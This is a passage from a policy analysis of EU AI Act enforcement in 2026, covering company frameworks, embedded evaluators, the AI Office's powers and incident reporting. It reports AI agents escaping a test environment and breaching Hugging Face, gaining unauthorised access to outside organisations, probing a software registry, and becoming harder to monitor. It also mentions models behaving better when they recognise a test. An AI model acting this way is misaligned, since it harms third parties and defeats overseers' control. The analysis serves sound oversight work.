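OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary discussed earlier, also serves as the company's framework under California's law. Several of its commitments are looser than the corresponding measures in the chapter.

| Subject | What the chapter requires | What OpenAI's summary promises |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | Run them at appropriate trigger points over the model's entire lifecycle | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
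| Independent external evaluators | Have them test each systemic risk, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input, which may include such evaluators |
| Six-monthly Model Report updates | May skip one if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and users haven't changed | May skip one if capabilities haven't "materially" changed |
| Framework updates | Give the AI Office the new text and a changelog within five business days of confirmation | Publish a changelog of material updates within 30 days |
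| Responsibility for risk | Define four kinds of responsibility across all levels of the company | The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk; the Preparedness Framework has more detail |

None of this proves a breach, because the full Framework may contain firmer wording and OpenAI may do more than it promises. Publishing the changelog would also help outsiders tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment more easily. But "may" is a strange word for a company to use when summarising a requirement, and someone who read only the summary would not learn that outside evaluation is normally compulsory.

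OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, shortly before enforcement began, describes how the company's practices fit the Code. It lists testing before release, system cards for major releases, a network of outside experts who try to make models misbehave, a public specification of model behaviour, and the company's two frameworks. Anyone can confirm that most of these exist. But OpenAI doesn't match them to particular measures or report any case where it departed from its Framework. It also doesn't mention the July break-in at Hugging Face by its own models, which would have been a natural test of how well those practices worked.

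Constantin reports that by the following month OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. The public summary refers readers to that framework for details of how OpenAI decides on launches, so the rewrite could change what the summary means even if its wording stays the same.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, says the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. The summary, published in May, names the Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, but this doesn't show which account is right. This matters because Measure 8.2 requires that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone would have to look at staffing records and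 talk to employees to find out whether they do.

Anthropic's stated position is closer to the chapter's approach. In July 2025, the company wrote that the Frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy. That December, it published a separate compliance framework for California's law. Anthropic has also argued that the law should explicitly forbid companies from lying about compliance with their frameworks or punishing employees who raise concerns. A ban on lying would deter false statements, but it would do less to deter vague ones, because they are seldom false.

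### What the public sees and what the AI Office sees

Graders and journalists work from a small part of the record. The table sorts a signatory's documents by who can read them.

| Who can read it | Documents |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk; anything else the company chooses to publish, such as system cards |
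| The AI Office, without asking | The full Framework, the full Model Report and reports of serious incidents |
| The AI Office, on request | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards; key decisions about risk; reasons for choosing particular methods |
| Normally only the company | Drafts, internal messages, abandoned tests, raw logs and the memories of the people involved |

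The public summaries may omit sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the company's safeguards if disclosed. The company can't omit these from the Model Report it gives to the AI Office, where only national security law can justify redactions. The AI Office may therefore have a detailed report even when the public summary is short.

The last row lists the evidence most likely to contradict the file. An early draft might describe a risk as serious where the final report says moderate, or a log might show a test that someone stopped when the score got too high. A regulator can ask for such records only if it suspects they exist.

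Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission text gives examples of possible signs of one: staff know what the Framework contains, feel comfortable raising concerns and use internal reporting channels, and the company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Some of these signs are harder to fake than a policy. A company can write a whistleblower policy in an afternoon, but it would have more trouble producing an honest anonymous survey in which most of the staff can describe what the policy says.

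### A checklist for responsibilities

Commitment 8 shows how to make an open duty easier to check. Measure 8.1 presumes that a company has defined responsibilities clearly enough if it assigns them, as appropriate for its risks, in the following way:

- A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
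- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and has no responsibility for research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board or an independent body assurance that the arrangements are adequate, with support from internal audit and, "as appropriate", from outside.

The most useful part is the separation of the executives who want to launch a model from the one who monitors the risk. An official can check this from job descriptions, but it is harder to judge what counts as a "suitable" body or when external assurance becomes appropriate.

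The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026, addresses these questions. It interprets the commitment based on its wording, context and purpose, and compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. From this analysis, it derives priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification.

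A checklist works well for questions with a factual answer. For example, an official could ask whether the executive who monitors risk also approves product launches, or whether the oversight committee met before the last release. The official would learn less by asking whether the committee had enough time, because any company would answer yes. Dates and times are more useful. If the committee received the assessment at 6 p.m. and approved the launch at 9 the next morning, it clearly had too little time. If the records also include the committee's questions and what the company changed in response, they are decent evidence that the committee influences the company's decisions.

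Records like these are convincing only if the company made them when it made the decisions, because a company that writes down its reasons a year later will probably remember them as better than they were. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions, but they may wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it.

### A rubric for model specifications

The duty to describe a model's intended behaviour in the Model Report could produce anything from a page of good intentions to a long rulebook. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from GovAI, argues that the specification is there to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate. It should therefore contain whatever could significantly affect systemic risk. Chan turns this into four questions:

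1. Does the specification include all the intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk?
2. Are its principles detailed enough to show that effect?
3. Does the company explain how the model should handle significant conflicts between principles and instructions?
4. Does it provide the system prompts for all its own products that use the model?

Rules that look alike can differ on the second question. A rule against helping people obtain CBRN weapons doesn't settle whether the model may explain in general terms how such weapons work, while a rule against giving any information about building them, even general facts, leaves much less doubt. Either could be defensible, but the AI Office can't assess the trade-off between safety and education until it knows which the company chose.

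The question about conflicts needs a limit because the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of principles. A specification with n principles has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 30 principles make 435 pairs, before counting conflicts with users' instructions. Chan would require companies to address only the significant conflicts, such as the one between honesty and withholding dangerous information. Companies could also rank all sources of instructions in a single order of authority, as OpenAI does in its specification.

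The rubric's best feature is that it directs the AI Office to other evidence. If a company advertises that its model can work alone for hours, but the model's specification has no rules about autonomy, the advertisement exposes the gap. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models had this gap, according to Chan. The Office could also compare the system prompts a company submits with those that outsiders have extracted from its products. A model's prompts can differ between products in ways that matter. For example, xAI told Grok 4 to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions in its chat product, but not in the version for developers.

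Three of the rubric's four questions depend on the word "significant", which companies can interpret almost as freely as "appropriate". Chan's examples narrow the meaning for the specified risks, since most companies would agree that weapons and autonomy count as significant. The examples help less with risks that nobody has listed.

A good specification also describes only what the company intends. But once the intention is precise, anyone with access to the model can test it. Suppose the rule is to refuse a certain kind of request, and the model refuses all n requests in a random sample. The upper end of the 95% interval for its failure rate is then roughly:

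3 ÷ n

If a model refuses 300 test requests in a row, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%. The test requests must resemble what real users would ask, including devious users, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Even with these limits, a few hundred requests can check a specific rule, but a promise to be "responsible" is too vague to check this way, however many requests are used.

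### Giving outsiders access like an employee's

Outsiders can also compare documents with practice by working within the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defines an embedded evaluation as one in which qualified independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators can see drafts and abandoned tests, and can ask an engineer why a number changed.

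Two signatories set up arrangements of this kind in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees such access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

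The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a public authority and stays whether or not the bank likes the findings, whereas METR is in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation. If a company can end or decline to renew the arrangement, evaluators have a reason to be tactful, even when nobody asks them to be.

Embedded evaluators may also struggle to meet the chapter's independence requirement, which rules out operational as well as financial dependence on the signatory. Someone who relies on the company for a desk, a login and daily access to its staff could be operationally dependent in the ordinary sense. The requirement is more sensibly read as excluding only dependence that affects the findings, since a stricter reading would disqualify the evaluators who know the company best.

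Redactions can also make an evaluator's conclusion look much milder without changing it. Suppose an evaluator writes that a company shortened a test because early results threatened the launch date. If the company redacts the reason as commercially confidential, readers learn only that the test was short.

The AI Office plans to discuss these issues at an online workshop in January 2027. In its call, the European Commission asks what evaluators should be able to see, and mentions internal-only models, training data, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how to resolve disputes about scope, when a company may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should show what is missing and whether the gaps affect the conclusions. Other possible topics include rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they have assessed.

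The workshop has some legal relevance because the chapter requires state-of-the-art model evaluations. If experts agree on how to do embedded evaluations well, and two leading companies already use them, the AI Office could argue that they are state of the art for some risks. A signatory might then need a good reason not to use them. That would be a big change, since companies entered the arrangement voluntarily only months earlier, and firms that cannot accommodate resident evaluators would surely resist it.

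### Would a yearly audit be better?

The chapter requires external assurance only "as appropriate", so a signatory can argue that its internal auditors are enough. Illinois has a stricter law, the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

A fixed yearly audit date prevents a company from delaying the audit until its records are in order or skipping it after a bad year. Auditors who return each year can also notice when a problem from the previous year hasn't been fixed.

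An auditor needs something definite to check. OpenAI, for example, says it is certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits. In a Type II audit, the auditor examines whether controls worked over a period, for example by sampling former employees and checking when the company closed their accounts. If 3 of 40 accounts stayed open for a month, the auditor has found a failure that reading the company's written policy would not have revealed.

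Much of a safety Framework isn't yet precise enough to audit. An auditor can sample launches and check whether the risk committee met before each one. But if the Framework requires only "appropriate" elicitation, the auditor must either accept the company's view of what is appropriate or replace it with another opinion. An audit can therefore show that a company fully complies with a weak Framework.

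Annual audits are also slow for an industry that releases several models a year. An auditor may be reviewing decisions about a model that the company has already replaced. Embedded evaluators can follow a decision as it happens, though they have less protection if the company dislikes what they see. Audits and embedded evaluators could complement each other. Measure 8.1 would not stop a signatory from using an audit done for Illinois as part of its external assurance in Europe, and the AI Office would have a good reason to ask for a copy.

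### What happened when factories had to write plans

Other industries have worked under similar rules for longer. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three points at which a government can intervene. It can tell firms what equipment or methods to use, limit the harm they cause, or require them to study their own risks and plan how to reduce them. The last is management-based regulation. Food-safety rules, for example, require producers to identify where contamination could occur and decide how to control it.

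Coglianese and Lazer find this approach most promising where firms differ too much for one method to suit them all, and where the government can't easily measure the harm. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. The approach also lets the regulator draw on what firms know about their own operations. But a firm may use this knowledge to write a plan that looks good and costs little, so the government still needs people who can recognise a bad plan.

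In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) tested whether planning rules reduce harm. Fourteen US states had required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan reductions, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using the plants' yearly reports of their toxic releases. Planning rules were associated with a fall in releases of about 30%, but the effect seemed to last only about six years.

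The result is encouraging because it suggests that compulsory plans can be more than paperwork. Making managers examine a process can change it, even if nobody orders a particular outcome. But the effect faded, perhaps because plants found the cheap improvements first and then mostly copied their previous plans.

The evidence applies only partly to AI. A plant that uses less solvent often saves money, so a plan may reveal savings that managers had overlooked. An AI company that adds monitoring or delays a launch usually loses money. The plants also reported their releases in pounds every year, so researchers could compare the plans with an outcome. Those figures were self-reported, but they measured what the rules were meant to reduce.

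Systemic risk has no such figure. Suppose that AI would otherwise cause one catastrophe every 20 years on average, and that planning duties reduce the rate by 30%, as in Bennear's study. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years would fall from about 63% to 50%. That would be a large benefit, but researchers could not reliably detect it from two decades of data. They could instead count near misses, successful attacks on safeguards and cases where a company broke its own Framework, which are more frequent. But companies would have to report these events consistently, and the count might rise only because companies had started to look harder.

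## What can the AI Office check and enforce?

The AI Office can check what a company writes about itself only by seeing records the company didn't volunteer or by testing the model. It has had the power to do both since 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 had already applied to providers for a year, but the Commission couldn't enforce them before that date.

The Act gives these powers to the Commission, which uses them through the AI Office. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A national regulator therefore can't step in if the Office is slow or short of staff.

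### What each power can test

Companies make two kinds of claim to the Office. Capability claims are about the model, for example that it falls below a cyber tier, and process claims are about the company's conduct, for example that it gave its evaluators 20 days. The table's right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Which claims it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Process claims, and capability claims only through the company's own results |
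| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Mainly capability claims, but also some process claims |
| Article 93 | Require safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Neither, since it acts on what the Commission has already found |
| Article 101 | Impose fines | Neither directly, but it punishes false claims of both kinds |

A request for information works best for checking claims about process, because the Office can ask for dated records such as minutes. It can also ask for the raw outputs of a test, but these can't show what the model would have done with better prompts.

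As adopted in 2024, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the provider's answers to information requests are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. When the Commission requests access, it must give its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline and state the fines for refusing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 added detailed rules on technical access and the selection of independent experts, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

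The kind of access matters because an official using the ordinary customer interface may see only refusals. With the model's weights, the Office's experts could retrain the model to remove those refusals, but they would need a lot of computing power and very good security. The law firm CMS reported that the draft regulation allowed for access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as programming interfaces. With access to the infrastructure, the Office could also check whether a company follows the processes it claims to, such as limiting how fast data can leave its servers.

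Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a provider based on what it finds, and a provider that ignores a request can be fined. Before requesting measures, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding.

Under *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Failing to comply with an information request, or answering it incorrectly, is itself an infringement, so a company that hides a bad test result from the Office risks a fine even if its model is safe.

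The Commission must show a provider its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing any fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. It must also take into account commitments made in codes of practice. This could help a signatory that kept its commitments, though the text doesn't specify how much. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

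The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated their significance. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

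The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. The questions to these developers covered:

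- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The safety questions are mostly about process. As reported, companies do not have to prove in any of their answers that a model is below a tier. Starting with process is sensible because companies can answer with documents and the Office can compare their answers, though these are still the companies' own descriptions of what they do.

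The Commission took a harder tone in September as reports of escaped agents accumulated. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and self-improving AI (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

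Five days later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The topics of these requests, which Virkkunen listed in a speech that day, match those of the August round, so they may be the same requests.

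By 24 November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The answer could affect how much weight the Office should give to the companies' other evidence.

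No formal evaluation, order or fine under these powers is publicly known as of 5 December 2026. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Office could have begun an evaluation without announcing it. But it can't settle a disputed capability claim by sending more questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on the EU to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their compute use and test results.

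### When did Brussels learn about Hugging Face?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was an early test of the duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the platform's infrastructure. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the breach by 22 July, when Pană reported it in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne* (2026).

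Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI also notified the AI Office. The date isn't public, but Euractiv had reported the notification by 26 August, so it could have come before the public disclosure or several weeks after.

Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was on time. If the event was a serious cybersecurity breach, the chapter's five-day deadline applied, and the AI Office should be able to check whether OpenAI met it. If the report was late, fining OpenAI might still be difficult. The reporting duty existed in July, but the Commission's power to impose fines began only on 2 August. A failure to report that continued into August would be easier to fine than a late report that arrived in July.

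Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. His remarks appear in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI bypassed the AI Office. Incident reports go to regulators, so a member of parliament could first read about an incident on a blog even if the Office had known for days. The complaint does show that the public has no official source for checking whether the Office was told. A short notice from the Office with the date of the first report, and no technical details, would have settled the question.

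### Was it a serious incident?

A company has to report an incident only if it is "serious", and lawyers disagree about whether this breach was. The table compares each harm in the Act's definition, as DLA Piper quotes it, with what is publicly known about the breach. The right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Harm in the definition | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to someone's health | There is no sign of either |
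| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Doubtful, because a platform for sharing AI models isn't an obvious example and the disruption would have to be irreversible |
| Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Possible if the models reached personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Possible if "property" includes data and computer systems, and the damage was serious enough |

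The definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which supports the argument for reporting. Herbosch, who concluded in a co-written article that the breach was reportable, is a member of the Scientific Panel, but the article isn't an opinion of the panel.

OpenAI's notification doesn't settle the legal question. Under the Commission's reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out, so a cautious company has good reason to report a doubtful case.

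Whether the Act covers the test at all is also disputed. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts incidents during testing outside the Act's scope. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the *New York Times* also placed the breach in a murky area for enforcement.

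OpenAI could argue that the exemption applies because it ran the test in a closed environment before releasing a model. The Commission could reply that the harm took place on another company's live systems. It would have a second argument if one of the models was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption is harder to apply to a model that customers can already use. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. The case is less clear for OpenAI's internal research model.

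If the exemption applied whenever a company was testing, the reporting duty would miss some of the incidents that matter most for loss of control, because a model is most likely to run without its usual safeguards during a dangerous-capability test. That is a good reason for lawmakers to narrow the exemption, but a court might still apply it as written.

OpenAI reported less about other incidents. On 11 September, independent researchers published an account saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received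 no formal report. OpenAI also filed no report about its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the RubyGems incident clearly fits the Act's definition, so OpenAI may have complied with the law. But the RubyGems incident supports Benifei's worry better, because outside researchers made it public about four months after it happened. If a regulator relies on companies to decide which incidents are serious, it will learn late about some that they consider minor.

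### Does the Office have enough people?

The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. The *New York Times* put the AI safety unit at about 40 people two months later. The Code's drafters had asked for 100. The nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

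Reviewing Model Reports could occupy more than half of the 36 people. To use hypothetical numbers, if ten providers each released three models a year, and reviewing each Model Report properly took four people eight weeks, the 30 reports would take 960 person-weeks. That is full-time work for about 22 people, at 44 weeks a year each. The other 14 would have to cover Frameworks, incidents, information requests and any evaluations, and one contested evaluation could occupy much of that group.

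Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying the safety of AI systems, has become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and will support model testing. The members of the Scientific Panel also advise the Office on evaluation methods, but they serve renewable two-year terms and are not permanent evaluators.

The Office also opened three channels for information, which the European Commission promises to treat confidentially:

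- a complaint tool, which anyone can use to report infringements by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises
- a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or models
- a channel for companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model

The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for checking companies' claims about their processes. An employee may know that a company cut a test short or that its chief risk officer never saw the results, which an outside evaluator can't easily find out. The tools fit independent researchers less well. Someone who discovers an attack by OpenAI's agents may not work with OpenAI or build on its models, and would then have to present the discovery as a complaint about an AI system.

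Critics say the Office is still too weak. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. The Commission replies that enforcement has already started. Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and Virkkunen has pointed to the information requests. She has also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. The Commission is recruiting more staff for the Office, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

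Another criticism is that the Office depends on companies for its expertise, which more staff would only partly address. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a peer-reviewed study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón comparing the Act, the Code and the 2019 ethics guidelines. They argue that large companies have become "co-stewards" of the rules because they help decide what risk assessment and safety mean in practice and own much of the infrastructure. This could help established firms shape the rules in their favour and leave less room for democratic control.

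The criticism partly applies to the chapter, since companies write their own tiers and the providers' shared opinion helps define best practice. The pool of independent experts is also small. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Scientific Panel, founded Apollo Research, one of the evaluators embedded at OpenAI. Panel members must declare their interests, and excluding everyone who has worked with a frontier company would exclude many of the people who know how to test its models. But Oleart and Flores Moleón studied policy documents, which can't show whether officials defer to companies in actual cases. The AI Office rejected OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents as insufficient, which is slight evidence that officials don't always defer.

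### Can the Office reject a company's tier?

Suppose a company's cyber tier starts at a score of 40% on its own hacking tasks, while its competitors' tiers start at 20% on theirs. The company releases a model that scores below 40%, and the AI Office thinks the threshold is far too lenient. No court ruling or published Commission decision settles whether the Office can reject that threshold.

Because the Code is voluntary, a company can't settle a dispute over its compliance with the Act by pointing to its Framework. The Commission can't fine the company merely for writing a lenient tier unless it finds an infringement of the Act.

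The rest is open to argument. The chapter requires the company to justify how its tiers keep risk acceptable and to keep its Framework at least state of the art. If the company had no evidence for 40%, the Office could conclude that it hadn't carried out Measure 4.1. The company would then have to show compliance on that point without relying on the Code. It might answer that its tasks are easier than its competitors', so 40% on its test is equivalent to 20% on theirs. The Office would have to run the tests on the same model to check this.

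To fine a company, the Commission would need to show that it breached Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission could argue that a company doesn't mitigate a risk if its safeguards become due only after the model is dangerous. The company would reply that Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, and that the Commission can't punish it for exceeding a limit that nobody had set. EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties, so a court would have to take this reply seriously. The reply would be persuasive in a dispute over whether a tier should be set at 20% or 25%, but much less so if the company had set it at 95%.

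The Commission would also have to prove intention or negligence. That would be difficult if the company had explained its tier in detail and sent the Framework to the Office months earlier. A long silence from the Office would make negligence harder to prove, but it would not amount to approval, because EU courts generally protect a company's expectations only when an authority has given it precise assurances.

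The Office would probably do better to test the model than to dispute the tier. As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. If the Office's experts used better tools and the model then broke into several well-defended test networks, the Commission could require identity checks and monitoring regardless of the company's Framework. It wouldn't have to prove that 40% was the wrong number, but it would need a convincing evaluation and a team able to defend the result against the company's own specialists.

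This would fix one model but might leave the tier in place for the next. Article 93 also lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention Article 55, so the Commission has no equally clear power to order the company to rewrite its tier. However, if the company offered in a structured dialogue to start its tier at 20%, the Commission could make that commitment binding. A company has more reason to make that offer if it expects to lose an argument about the Office's test results.
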